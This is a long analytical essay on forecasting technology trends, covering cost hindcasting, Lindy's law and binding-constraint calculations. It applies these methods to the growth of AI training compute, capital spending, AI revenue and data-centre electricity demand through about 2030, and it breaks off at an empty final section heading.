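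They began with 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Most were chemicals, but the set also included milk, beer, televisions and computer hardware. Milk became about 2% cheaper a year, solar panels 10%, transistors 39% and DNA sequencing 57%. Technologies that improved faster also had larger year-to-year shocks in cost.

They then ran a test called hindcasting. For each technology, they picked a past year, hid all later data, and estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes. From that they forecast the cost in every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. Repeating this from every possible starting year produced 6,391 forecasts to compare with the real costs.

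If the model is right, the average squared error of a forecast *τ* years ahead should grow in proportion to

*τ* + *τ*²/*m*

where *m* is the number of yearly changes used to estimate the drift. The first term comes from the shocks, which add up even if the forecaster knows the true drift exactly. The second comes from misjudging the drift, a mistake that repeats every year. Taking the square root gives the typical size of an error, which the table compares with that of a one-year forecast.

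| Years ahead | With 5 yearly changes | With 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.6 |
| 20 | 9.1 | 5.6 |

These errors are measured in logarithms, so they multiply. If a one-year forecast is typically off by a factor of 1.1, a twenty-year forecast based on five yearly changes is typically off by a factor of 1.1 to the power 9.1, or about 2.4.

The observed errors grew with time as the formula predicts, but they were larger than expected at every distance, with squared errors about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond fixed this by assuming that shocks persist, so that a year of unusually fast progress tends to be followed by another. They chose the strength of this effect to match the errors, and the value they needed was much higher than the average they measured from the individual technologies. The fit is therefore weaker evidence than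 a successful prediction made in advance, although a single adjustment worked for all twenty distances.

They applied the method to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, and found about a 5% chance that the price would be higher in 2030. They forecast a median price of about 15 cents per watt in 2030, with a 95% range from 2 cents to almost $1.20. Someone planning a factory could use such a range, since it includes the possibility that the trend fails.

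The model has no term for a bend, but real costs sometimes changed course, so the measured errors include the effect of past bends. Two results suggest that bends were not common enough to spoil the method. Forecasts improved when they used more years of history, which would not happen if old rates quickly became irrelevant. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead were also not significantly too optimistic. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than predicted, though few technologies had records long enough to check.

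Farmer and Lafond selected technologies by using each one's full history to decide whether its cost was falling, which a forecaster in the past could not have done. The 13 they dropped include nuclear power, whose cost rose, as well as crude oil and American corn. They report that adding or removing data made little difference to the basic results, but the selection still favours technologies that kept improving.

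The error bars apply best to costs with a long record, forecast about a decade ahead or less. Costs can fall for decades without reaching a firm limit, whereas the number of internet users can't exceed the number of people. Knowing cumulative production doesn't seem to improve cost forecasts much. Experience curves, which use it to predict cost, did about as well as simple trends over time in earlier tests by Nagy and colleagues. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) later gave experience curves error bars of the same kind.

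### Lindy's law

On Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recommends Lindy's law for trends that forecasters don't understand at all. Under this rule, something of unknown lifespan will probably continue for about as long as it already has. He gives the example of a walker who knows nothing about geysers and passes one that last erupted 100,000 years ago. It would be a strange coincidence for the walker to arrive in the final hour of so long a wait. But if the geyser had last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour would be quite likely.

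The arithmetic follows from assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment in the trend's life. If the trend has lasted *a* years and this is a fraction *r* of its whole life, then its life is *a*/*r* years in total. Every value of *r* between 0 and 1 is equally likely, so

chance of lasting at least *x* more years = *a* / (*a* + *x*)

The same formula results if lifespans follow a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, in which the share of trends that last beyond a given age is inversely proportional to that age.

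Alexander dates the current era of AI progress from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. Its chance of lasting two more years is then 7/9, so its chance of ending sooner is 2/9, or 22%. Its chance of lasting seven more years is 7/14, or one half, so its median remaining life is seven years. He writes that the trend should continue for another seven years "on average", but the average under this distribution is infinite, because a few trends last enormously long. For the mean to be seven years, the distribution's exponent would have to be 2. The chance of an end within two years would then be 1 − (7/9)², or 40%, and the median remaining life would be less than three years.

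Even with an exponent of 1, the law gives a very wide 95% range for the remaining life of a seven-year-old trend, from about two months to 273 years. The estimate also depends on the trend's start date, which Alexander's rule sets at the last time the trend changed shape. If growth sped up two years ago, the rule gives a 50% chance that the new rate will end within the next two years.

The lifespans of trends may not fit Lindy's law, either. If every trend had the same 10% chance of ending each year, an old trend would be no more likely to last than a new one. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which applies the law to signals from alien civilisations, cites the philosopher Toby Ord's 2023 conclusion that many different mechanisms produce the Lindy effect, and that it can guide people who know little about lifespans.

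A trend's expected remaining life can grow with its age simply because observers don't know how fragile it is. Suppose that half of all trends have a 50% chance of ending each year and half have a 5% chance. A new trend will last 11 years on average. After seven years, fewer than 1% of the fragile trends are left but 70% of the sturdy ones are, so a surviving trend is almost certainly sturdy and will last nearly 20 more years on average. The trend is no stronger than before, but the observer has learned which kind it is. Expected remaining life then almost stops growing, because further survival adds little information. For it to keep growing in proportion to age, as in Lindy's law, trends would have to differ far more widely in how fragile they are.

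People also rarely come across a trend at a random moment, because they tend to notice it once it has become conspicuous. If people noticed trends only in the second half of a trend's life, a seven-year-old trend would have a 44% chance of ending within two years and could last at most another seven. The opposite bias can arise if a trend becomes conspicuous early, as when investors publicise a new technology before it has many users.

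Sandberg and colleagues add that the argument applies to time, not to the height of the curve. An S-curve is near zero or near its ceiling most of the time, so it is unlikely to be halfway up at a random moment. They accept that the argument can apply to the date of the inflection point when the start is known, but they advise caution and cite two critiques by the physicist Carlton Caves.

Forecasters should disregard Lindy's law when they know a trend has a limit. The law would give a 90-year-old a 72% chance of reaching 125, but *The shortness of human life constitutes its limit* (2018) puts the chance that any human survives past that age at 1 in 10,000. The law is also unsuitable for forecasting the airspeed of a jet whose compressor can withstand only a certain temperature.

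Trends that have already ended offer a rough test of the rule. Single-processor speed grew by about 50% a year from 1986 until 2003. In 1996 the rule would have given 2006 as the median date for this growth to end, only three years late. In 2002 it would have given 2018, but the growth ended a year later. The rule can't detect an approaching end, and it predicts the longest remaining life for a trend just before the trend stops. It is useful mainly as a starting point when there is no other information, and as a check on claims that a trend must end next year merely because all trends end.

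### Finding the binding constraint

Alexander himself prefers understanding the process behind a trend to relying on Lindy's law. To understand the process, a forecaster lists the inputs the trend consumes, finds out how much of each exists and how fast its supply can grow, and calculates which will run short first and limit the trend.

If use of an input grows by a factor *g* each year, and its supply by a smaller factor *s*, the time until use catches up with supply is

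years left = ln(supply ÷ use) / (ln *g* − ln *s*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that a company's output doubles every year and that each unit of output takes a fixed amount of floor space, electricity and staff time. The figures below are invented.

| Input | Share of supply already in use | Growth of supply per year | Years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor space | 0.1% | 0% | 10.0 |
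| Electricity | 12.5% | 40% | 5.8 |
| Skilled staff | 5% | 10% | 5.0 |

Staff run short first because the supply of electricity, which looks like the scarcest input today, is growing quickly. In year 5, output growth slows to 10% a year, the rate at which the supply of staff grows, and output's doubling time rises from one year to more than seven. The trend turns abruptly into a slower exponential, rather than gradually approaching a ceiling as a logistic curve would.

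Removing one constraint postpones a slowdown only until the next constraint takes effect. If the company halved the staff it needs per unit, and staff were the only limit, the slowdown would come 14 months later. But electricity would then run short first, in year 5.8, so the company would gain only ten months.

The calculation can be wrong if the list of inputs is incomplete or if the amount needed per unit changes. Shortages raise prices, and higher prices bring in more supply and encourage people to use less. Engineers got past the 1972 limit on transistor size by changing the design. Koomey thinks the International Energy Agency's solar scenarios left out the falling cost of panels. A forecaster can reduce the risk of such errors by asking what people would do if each constraint began to limit growth, and how long that would take. Companies can hire staff from competitors within months,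 but a power station may take years to build.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) compared this approach directly with curve fitting, using 33 quarters of data on homes that had installed solar panels to predict the next five quarters. A Bass curve, an S-curve in which some people adopt a product on their own and others imitate them, missed by 47% on average. A model of how households decide when to buy missed by 16%, and a simpler statistical model of each household's chance of adopting missed by 22%. Much of the improvement therefore came from using data on individual households. The study attributes the Bass curve's failure to the early stage of adoption, before the data had taken on an S-shape. Its forecasts cover one product over little more than a year, too short a time for a distant ceiling to matter.

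Counting what people plan to build can also help, if they are committed to building it. Cremieux tested 13 ways of forecasting American solar, wind, battery and gas plants, using only information that was public the December before. All of them missed, but those that used the national register of planned plants did much better than projecting from the previous year, and their advantage was larger two years ahead. The same approach failed badly in Britain, where the database records planning permissions. The database implied 17 gigawatts of new solar capacity for 2025, but developers built less than one. American requests for grid connections didn't help either, because they included so many projects that nobody would build.

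A causal model is most reliable when its inputs are physical, countable and take longer to replace than the forecast period. It is least reliable for inputs such as new ideas, whose supply nobody can measure. Astral Codex Ten draws this distinction for AI. Forecasters know what data centres cost and how long they take to build, but nobody knows how long researchers will keep finding new sources of training data.

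A forecaster can still combine the methods by treating each input separately. In the invented example, the forecaster might estimate the electricity supply from a list of power stations under construction, and the staff needed per unit from a trend with error bars. If, on that trend, staff could plausibly run short anywhere between year 4 and year 8, electricity becomes the more likely constraint in the later part of that range, and better information about power stations is more useful than another year of data on output. For a forecast only two years ahead, none of the three inputs limits output, and extending the output trend would give nearly the same answer with much less work.

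## Computing power used to train the largest AI models

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It depends on countable inputs such as chips, months and dollars, so forecasters have often tried to predict which will run short first. Early forecasts expected money to run out within a few years. Growth did slow, but while training was still cheap, and compute has since grown four- or fivefold a year.

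### OpenAI's trend line

The debate began in May 2018 with OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, better known as "AI and Compute". It compared the computing power used to train well-known AI systems, from AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, to AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that taught itself the board game Go. Training compute had risen 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Between 1959 and 2012 it had doubled only about every two years, as Moore's law would predict.

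Few developers published their training compute, so OpenAI often estimated it from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed × training time × share of peak speed achieved

AlexNet trained for about 5.5 days on two graphics chips, each with a peak speed of 1.58 trillion operations a second. If the chips achieved a third of that speed, they performed 5 × 10¹⁷ operations in total. Counting the multiplications and additions in the network gives almost the same answer. OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is enough to measure a 300,000-fold increase.

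Faster chips accounted for part of the growth, but most of it came from researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them. OpenAI expected cost to end this growth eventually, but the hardware for the largest training runs still cost less than $10 million, and the world spent $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the trend should continue for five more years.

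### Forecasts that money would run out

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, calculated when that trend would become unaffordable. Compute was growing tenfold about once a year, while the price of a given amount of computing fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest run therefore rose tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (A slip in the formula makes these figures slightly too long, and the correct range is 1.05 to 1.28.)

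Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at about $10 million. If the trend continued, a single training run would cost roughly $20 billion, as much as Amazon's or Google's research budget, after 3.5 to 4.5 years, and $200 billion, or 1% of American output, after five or six. Much cheaper hardware might add another three or four years, so Carey concluded that the trend could last ten years at most.

In *AI and Compute* (2022), Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) repeated the exercise with cloud prices. They found that by June 2026 a training run on OpenAI's trend line would cost more than US annual GDP. If computing power per dollar doubled every two years, that date would move only to May 2027. They also calculated that by the end of 2025 a single run would need every AI chip in every data centre for three years. If there were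 ten times as many chips as they estimated, this would happen only one year later.

Lohn and Musser expected the trend to break within two or three years, if it hadn't already, and thought it would probably slow rather than stop. The table compares models that were the largest of their time with OpenAI's trend line, extended from the level Lohn and Musser give for 2020. The estimates for the models come from Epoch AI, with the one for Grok 4 taken from a later summary.

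| Model | Released | Training compute (FLOP) | OpenAI's trend line (FLOP) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 3 × 10²³ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 6-fold |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 1.8 × 10²⁷ | 90-fold |
| Gemini Ultra | December 2023 | 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁸ | 200-fold |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁹ | 1,000-fold |

Carey, Lohn and Musser were right that the trend would break, and Brockman was wrong. But training compute kept growing, rising more than 1,600-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or 4.3-fold a year. Lohn and Musser had doubted that developers could spread training over many more processors. The largest system they described used 4,480 chips, but by 2025 xAI was training Grok 3 in a data centre with over 100,000.

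Growth also didn't slow for the reason Carey gave. Epoch AI found that growth in training compute among the ten largest models at any time fell to about 4.2-fold a year around 2018, when the biggest runs cost perhaps a few million dollars. One possible explanation is that early researchers had been using far less hardware than was available, so they could scale up quickly until a run needed more than about 10²² operations. After that, they had to build dedicated clusters of chips. Epoch AI isn't confident in this explanation, and the estimated date of the slowdown depends on choices such as whether to include AlphaGo Zero, which used most of its compute to simulate games.

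Slower growth postponed the economic limit by years. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) reports that the cost of the largest runs has grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, a $10 million run in 2018 would become a $200 billion run in about eleven years, twice as long as Carey calculated. The forecasters assumed reasonable budgets but used a growth rate that was already out of date.

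### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 into the three factors that multiply together to give training compute. The shares in the last column are calculated from Epoch AI's growth rates.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69-fold | 41% |
| Length of the training run | 1.53-fold | 33% |
| Speed of each chip | 1.41-fold | 27% |

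These rates multiply to about 3.6-fold a year, a little below the measured 4.2-fold, because some models lack data on at least one factor. Developers also seem to have used slightly more of their chips' capacity each year.

Chip speed could keep growing for some years, since AI chips still use far more energy per operation than the estimated minimum for standard transistor circuits. The number of chips depends on factories, electricity and money. The length of training runs will stop growing first. GPT-4 is thought to have trained for about 100 days in 2022. If runs had lengthened 1.4-fold a year since then, they would have reached a full year in 2026.

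A run much longer than that defeats its own purpose, because the developer spends it using old hardware and old methods. Suppose that a model has to be ready on a fixed date, and that the developer can't add chips once training starts. If training starts *d* years before that date, it lasts *d* years but uses the chips the developer could afford *d* years earlier. If affordable computing speed grows at a continuous rate *g*, then

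training compute ∝ *d* × e^(−*gd*)

which is greatest when *d* = 1/*g*. With the growth rates for chip number and chip speed in the table, *g* is 0.87 and the best length is about 14 months. If better methods also doubled the value of each operation every year, it would fall to less than eight months.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* also considers it unlikely that training runs will last significantly longer than a year. It estimates that training compute has grown 4.8-fold a year since 2020, with longer runs contributing a factor of 1.4. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall to 3.4-fold a year and the doubling time would rise from 5.3 months to 6.8. Developers could make up the difference only by adding chips faster. Some already train one model across several data centres, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI with GPT-4.5.

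### Epoch AI's forecast for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It considered four constraints: electricity, chips, data and latency (the unavoidable delays within training). For each, it estimated the supply in 2030 and how much one developer could obtain, then calculated the largest training run this would allow. It assumed a run would last two to nine months.

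| Constraint | Largest possible run in 2030 (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Electricity across several regions | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be possible, about 10,000 times as many as for GPT-4. It expected electricity to run short first and chips second, but the ranges of its estimates overlap so much that data could run short first instead.

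Chip supply depended particularly on the production of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds an AI chip, and on advanced packaging, which joins that memory to the processor. Epoch AI estimated from manufacturers' expansion plans that one developer could devote the equivalent of 100 million H100s to a single training run, with a range of 20 million to 400 million. The H100 was Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time and is still the usual unit for comparing computing capacity. 100 million H100s could perform 9 × 10²⁹ operations over the run, so a run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would need about 22 million for the same length of time.

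Latency sets a limit that buying more chips can't remove. A model learns in steps. In each step it processes a batch of tokens, and the computer then adjusts the model's internal numbers before the next step begins. The shortest possible run therefore takes

training time = (tokens ÷ batch size) × shortest time per step

Adding chips can shorten a training run only up to a point, because its steps must run one after another. Suppose a hypothetical model trains on 100 trillion tokens in batches of 50 million, and each step takes at least five seconds. Training then takes 2 million steps and at least about 116 days, however many chips the developer owns. Larger batches reduce the number of steps, but above a certain size, further increases add little to the progress made in each step. Larger models tend to have more layers, and each layer needs the output of the one before, so each step takes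 longer.

The lower end of the range for the latency limit is 15 times the compute of the training run that Epoch AI forecast for 2030. If training compute grew fourfold a year, it would reach that level about two years later. Epoch AI calculated this limit for 2024 hardware, and faster connections between chips could raise it.

Training compute was in line with the forecast as of mid-2025. Fourfold annual growth from Gemini Ultra would give 4.5 × 10²⁶ operations by July 2025, and Grok 4 used about 5 × 10²⁶. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ during 2030, training compute has to grow three- to fourfold a year from there.

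Chips don't look like an obstacle so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If it could use half of its chips for one training run, it would need 44 million, 26 times as many. Its capacity would have to grow 1.9- to 2.3-fold a year until 2030, and it roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. The analysis covered only what was feasible, not whether anyone would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars required.

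### Longer construction times

In mid-2025, Epoch AI argued that investment in computing power would slow well before 2030 because larger projects take longer to build.

| What the developer has to do | Value of its computing equipment | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | under $30 million | almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
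| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Expand a chip factory | $30 billion | about 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Nobody knows how much a model trained with a thousand times more compute would earn, and overestimating this would be ruinous. Epoch AI therefore expects investors to expand in stages, perhaps tenfold at a time, and to look at the returns from one stage before paying for the next. Long construction times would then delay expansion more than if investors paid for several stages at once.

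The article's best estimate was that each tenfold increase adds about a year to this delay. OpenAI then had roughly $15 billion worth of computing equipment, which was growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. The added delays would push this to around 2035 and reduce average growth over the decade to about 1.5-fold a year. The one-year figure is a rough judgement, and elsewhere the article implies eight months.

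Events since then do not show the slowdown. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. xAI showed that developers can build faster than usual by finishing the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days. But these projects cost billions or tens of billions of dollars, and the longest delays in the table start only when developers need new chip factories. Meta expects its Hyperion data centre, which will use more than 1.5 gigawatts, to take four or five years.

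Even if investment in equipment slows, training runs can keep growing for a while because developers can give a larger share of their chips to the biggest run. Epoch AI thought this could sustain fivefold growth for another year or two.

### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Before GPT-5, each full generation of OpenAI's GPT models used roughly 100 times the compute of the one before. On that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed 10²⁷ operations to train, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. But OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with less compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Some commentators took this as a sign that making models larger no longer worked.

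Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives another explanation. Developers first pre-train a model to predict large amounts of text, then improve it in post-training, for instance by rewarding it for solving problems correctly. Until 2024, pre-training typically used 100 times as much compute as post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to use much more post-training productively, so that models learned to reason through problems at length. These methods let a model reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training.

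Epoch AI illustrates the saving with a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, a model could perform as well with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training. OpenAI could have applied these methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but it would have needed more experiments and more problems to train the model on, and competitors were already ahead of OpenAI in coding. OpenAI probably scaled up post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

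A developer can make this saving only once. One estimate put the growth of post-training compute at tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would rise from 1% of pre-training compute to the same amount in eight months, and any further increase would then be expensive. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but outsiders have no reliable figure for its training compute to check this prediction against.

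The largest models were not always the best ones. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, while the compute used in the largest training runs grew about fivefold a year. Some of the largest models, such as Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, did not clearly beat smaller competitors. OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, counting experiments as well as the final training run. Its projected spending on research computing rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025.

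### The position in late 2026

There are no reliable estimates of training compute for the closed frontier models of 2026, because their developers keep the details secret. In September 2026 the largest training run in Epoch AI's summary was still that of Grok 4, a model more than a year old. If the trend of four- to fivefold growth a year had held, the largest run by October 2026 would have used around 3 × 10²⁷ operations, but nobody outside the companies can say whether such a run took place.

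Half of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 could perform a training run of about 2 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, running at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed. But OpenAI also needed those chips for experiments, which took up most of its computing in 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Chip sales offer better evidence about 2026 than the models do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it had grown roughly sixfold. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second.

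The world's total stock of AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, by Epoch AI's count. It has grown faster than sales because it started small, so each year's purchases were large compared with what was already installed. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will gradually slow to that rate. Training compute can grow faster than the stock only while the largest training runs keep taking a larger share of the world's chips or keep getting longer. That share can still rise somewhat, because the leading developers use less than half of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI expects OpenAI and Anthropic in particular to take a larger share.

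Developers need more of their chips for inference, or running finished models for customers. OpenAI used more compute for research and training than for inference in 2024, but split it about evenly in 2025. This shift slows the growth of training runs if the stock of chips is fixed. But inference brings in revenue that pays for more chips, so heavier use could eventually support larger training runs.

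### How long spending can grow

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned capital spending of about $725 billion for 2026, up 77% on the year before, according to Financial Times figures reported by Tom's Hardware. Most new AI data centres in the United States depend on companies like these. The total includes some warehouses and ordinary computing equipment, so the companies planned to spend less than $725 billion on AI.

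World output is roughly $120 trillion a year. If it grows by 5% a year before inflation is taken out, the formula for a binding constraint gives the time until spending reaches any given share of it. For 5% of world output,

years left = ln(6,000 ÷ 725) / (ln 1.77 − ln 1.05) ≈ 4.0

and for all of it the answer is 9.8 years.

| Year | Capital spending at 77% growth ($ trillion) | Share of world output |
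|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.7 | 0.6% |
| 2028 | 2.3 | 1.7% |
| 2030 | 7.1 | 4.9% |
| 2032 | 22 | 14% |
| 2034 | 70 | 39% |
| 2036 | 219 | 112% |

Four companies can't spend more than the world produces, so the 77% growth rate has to fall before 2036, and it will probably fall long before then. Even 5% of world output would be an extraordinary amount for one industry to invest. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.55% of American output in 1966, by Carey's figures. The four companies already plan to spend the equivalent of more than 2% of American output in 2026, though some of that spending is abroad.

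Their own cash is a nearer limit. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the combined capital spending of the same four companies and Oracle is on course to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter of 2026. After that, they have to borrow, sell shares or use up savings to keep expanding, and growth depends on what lenders and shareholders expect AI to earn.

### Revenue against spending

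AI revenue has grown even faster than capital spending. OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve) was $6 billion in 2024 and more than $20 billion in 2025, according to Sherwood News. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, put it near $70 billion. Reuters, citing an unnamed source, reported that Anthropic's had passed $65 billion by the end of July. If these reports are right, the two companies together take in about $135 billion a year.

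Investors can reasonably expect AI revenue to catch up with costs. If that revenue tripled every year while capital spending grew by 77%, it would overtake spending in a little over three years. The four large companies also earn money from AI that this total leaves out, such as from better-targeted advertising. If demand exceeds the supply of chips, as AI companies say, new equipment should start earning money as soon as it is switched on.

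Sceptics can point out that a lot has to go right for this spending to pay off. Equipment that costs $725 billion and lasts five years loses $145 billion in value a year, more than the two companies' combined revenue. If both trends continued for another year, revenue would be about $400 billion, and the equipment bought in 2026 and 2027 would be losing about $400 billion in value a year, not counting electricity or staff. OpenAI's computing budget for 2026 alone would use up most of its revenue. Customers' gains are also uneven. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, only 37% of firms reported any effect of AI on their operating profit.

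The sceptics calculate that revenue has to keep tripling for about three years, which would bring it to several percent of world output, where it would face the same limit as spending. But so far revenue has grown as fast as investors needed. AI companies' sales are still growing at the rate the companies are building for, whereas the telecommunications companies of 2000 built for a growth rate that had ended three years earlier.

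If investors stopped increasing their spending, computing power would still grow, but more slowly. Chip performance per dollar has risen by about 49% a year, while the capacity sold each year has grown 2.5-fold annually. This implies that buyers have raised their spending by about 68% a year, close to the growth in the four companies' plans. With a constant budget, the capacity sold each year would grow by about 49% annually and double about every 21 months instead of every nine.

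## Electric power for AI data centres

Manufacturers can ship chips anywhere, but the chips sit idle until their data centre has electricity, which has to come through power lines or from a plant next to it. Lines and plants can both take years to build, so forecasters have often named power as the next binding constraint on AI, as Epoch AI did in 2024. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has since said that his company is short of power rather than chips, according to the newsletter ruima.

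Three quantities are easy to confuse: the power that the largest single site needs, the total for AI, and the total for all data centres, including those that run websites and business software. Local power lines and plants limit a single site, while national supply limits the totals. Some figures give capacity, the most power a facility can draw, and others give average use. Epoch AI estimates that AI data centres use 60–80% of their capacity on average.

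### The largest single site

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) covers 500 AI supercomputers, each a set of AI chips on one campus. Among the 57 that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up, the power needed per system doubled about once a year. The largest needed 13 megawatts in January 2019, and xAI's Colossus needed 300 megawatts in March 2025. Computing speed grew faster, by a factor of 2.5 a year, because the systems also did about a third more computing per watt each year.

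If the trend continues, the leading system will need 1 gigawatt in mid-2027, 2 in mid-2028 and 9 in mid-2030. Even an aluminium smelter needs only about 1 gigawatt, and the largest American power station, the Grand Coulee Dam, can generate just under 7.

So far, sites have grown slightly faster than this. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which serves Anthropic, first in early November 2026, with 1,037 megawatts. Epoch AI's database of sites lists Colossus 2 in Memphis at 1,246 megawatts. Both figures cover only the computing equipment, and about one in five such estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4. Cooling and other overheads typically add 20% to 40%, so the largest site can draw roughly 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, which is already more than Pilz and colleagues projected for mid-2027.

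The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Current construction plans imply slower growth. The largest planned site, Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment in the second quarter of 2028, a doubling time of about 16 months from New Carlisle's capacity in November 2026. But developers now take less than two years to turn empty land into a working data centre, so someone could still start a larger one in time for 2028.

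### The power for one training run

A training run may use only part of a site, so EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025) forecasts its power separately. EPRI is the research institute of the American electricity industry, and it worked with Epoch AI. Its main forecast combines three trends:

growth in power = growth in training compute ÷ (growth in efficiency × growth in run length)

EPRI assumed that training compute would keep growing 4.2-fold a year, with a range of 3.6 to 4.9. It expected chips to become 33% to 52% more efficient each year, partly by switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic. It also expected training runs to lengthen by 10% to 20% a year, which reduces the power needed by spreading the same work over more time. With middle values, power grows 4.2 ÷ (1.42 × 1.15), or about 2.6-fold a year.

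EPRI then drew many random combinations from these ranges, and most gave yearly growth of between 2.2-fold and 2.9-fold. The power needed for the largest training run would rise from about 100 megawatts in early 2025 to between 1 and 2 gigawatts by 2028 and between 4 and 16 gigawatts by 2030. The 2030 range is fourfold because modest differences in yearly growth compound over five years.

The power used by the largest training runs had grown only 2.2-fold a year since 2018. EPRI's central forecast is higher mainly because EPRI expects runs to lengthen more slowly and developers to compensate with more chips. If developers instead accepted slower growth in training compute, the bottom of the range would be the better guide. EPRI didn't model whether anyone could supply the power, and it doubted that growth at the top of the range was achievable.

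### The totals

EPRI also estimated the total for AI. The last row of the table is converted from the International Energy Agency's 2025 estimate of yearly consumption by all data centres. The agency estimated that they used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024 and expected this to double by 2030.

| | Recent level | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| AI, United States | 5 GW of capacity (2025) | over 50 GW |
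| AI, world | 10 GW of capacity (2025) | over 100 GW |
| All data centres, world | 47 GW on average (2024) | about 95 GW on average |

The projections for AI rest on weak data. EPRI extended several trends, including chip production and the capital spending of large technology companies, and got estimates from 60 to 140 gigawatts worldwide. The starting point is also uncertain. Epoch AI later put the world's AI capacity at about 30 gigawatts in the last quarter of 2025, three times EPRI's figure for that year. Some of the difference is growth during 2025, but EPRI had also relied on 2024 data.

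### Nine doublings

The United States generated an average of 477 gigawatts in 2023. If a one-gigawatt site doubled in size every year, it would need that much after 8.9 years, since 2⁹ is 512. A growing grid hardly delays this. With the grid growing at 3% a year, the formula for a binding constraint gives

years left = ln(477 ÷ 1) / (ln 2 − ln 1.03) ≈ 9.3

or about five months more. American electricity demand has not grown that fast over a whole decade since the 1980s.

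AI's total electricity use would reach this limit much sooner than any single site's would. AI already accounts for a few percent of American electricity use, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026). If its share is 4%, or 19 gigawatts, fewer than five doublings would take it to 100%. Doubling once within a year would take another 19 gigawatts, but a grid that grew by 3% that year would add only about 14 for all customers. Yearly doubling would therefore almost immediately need more power than the grid's normal growth can provide.

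### Queues, turbines and neighbours

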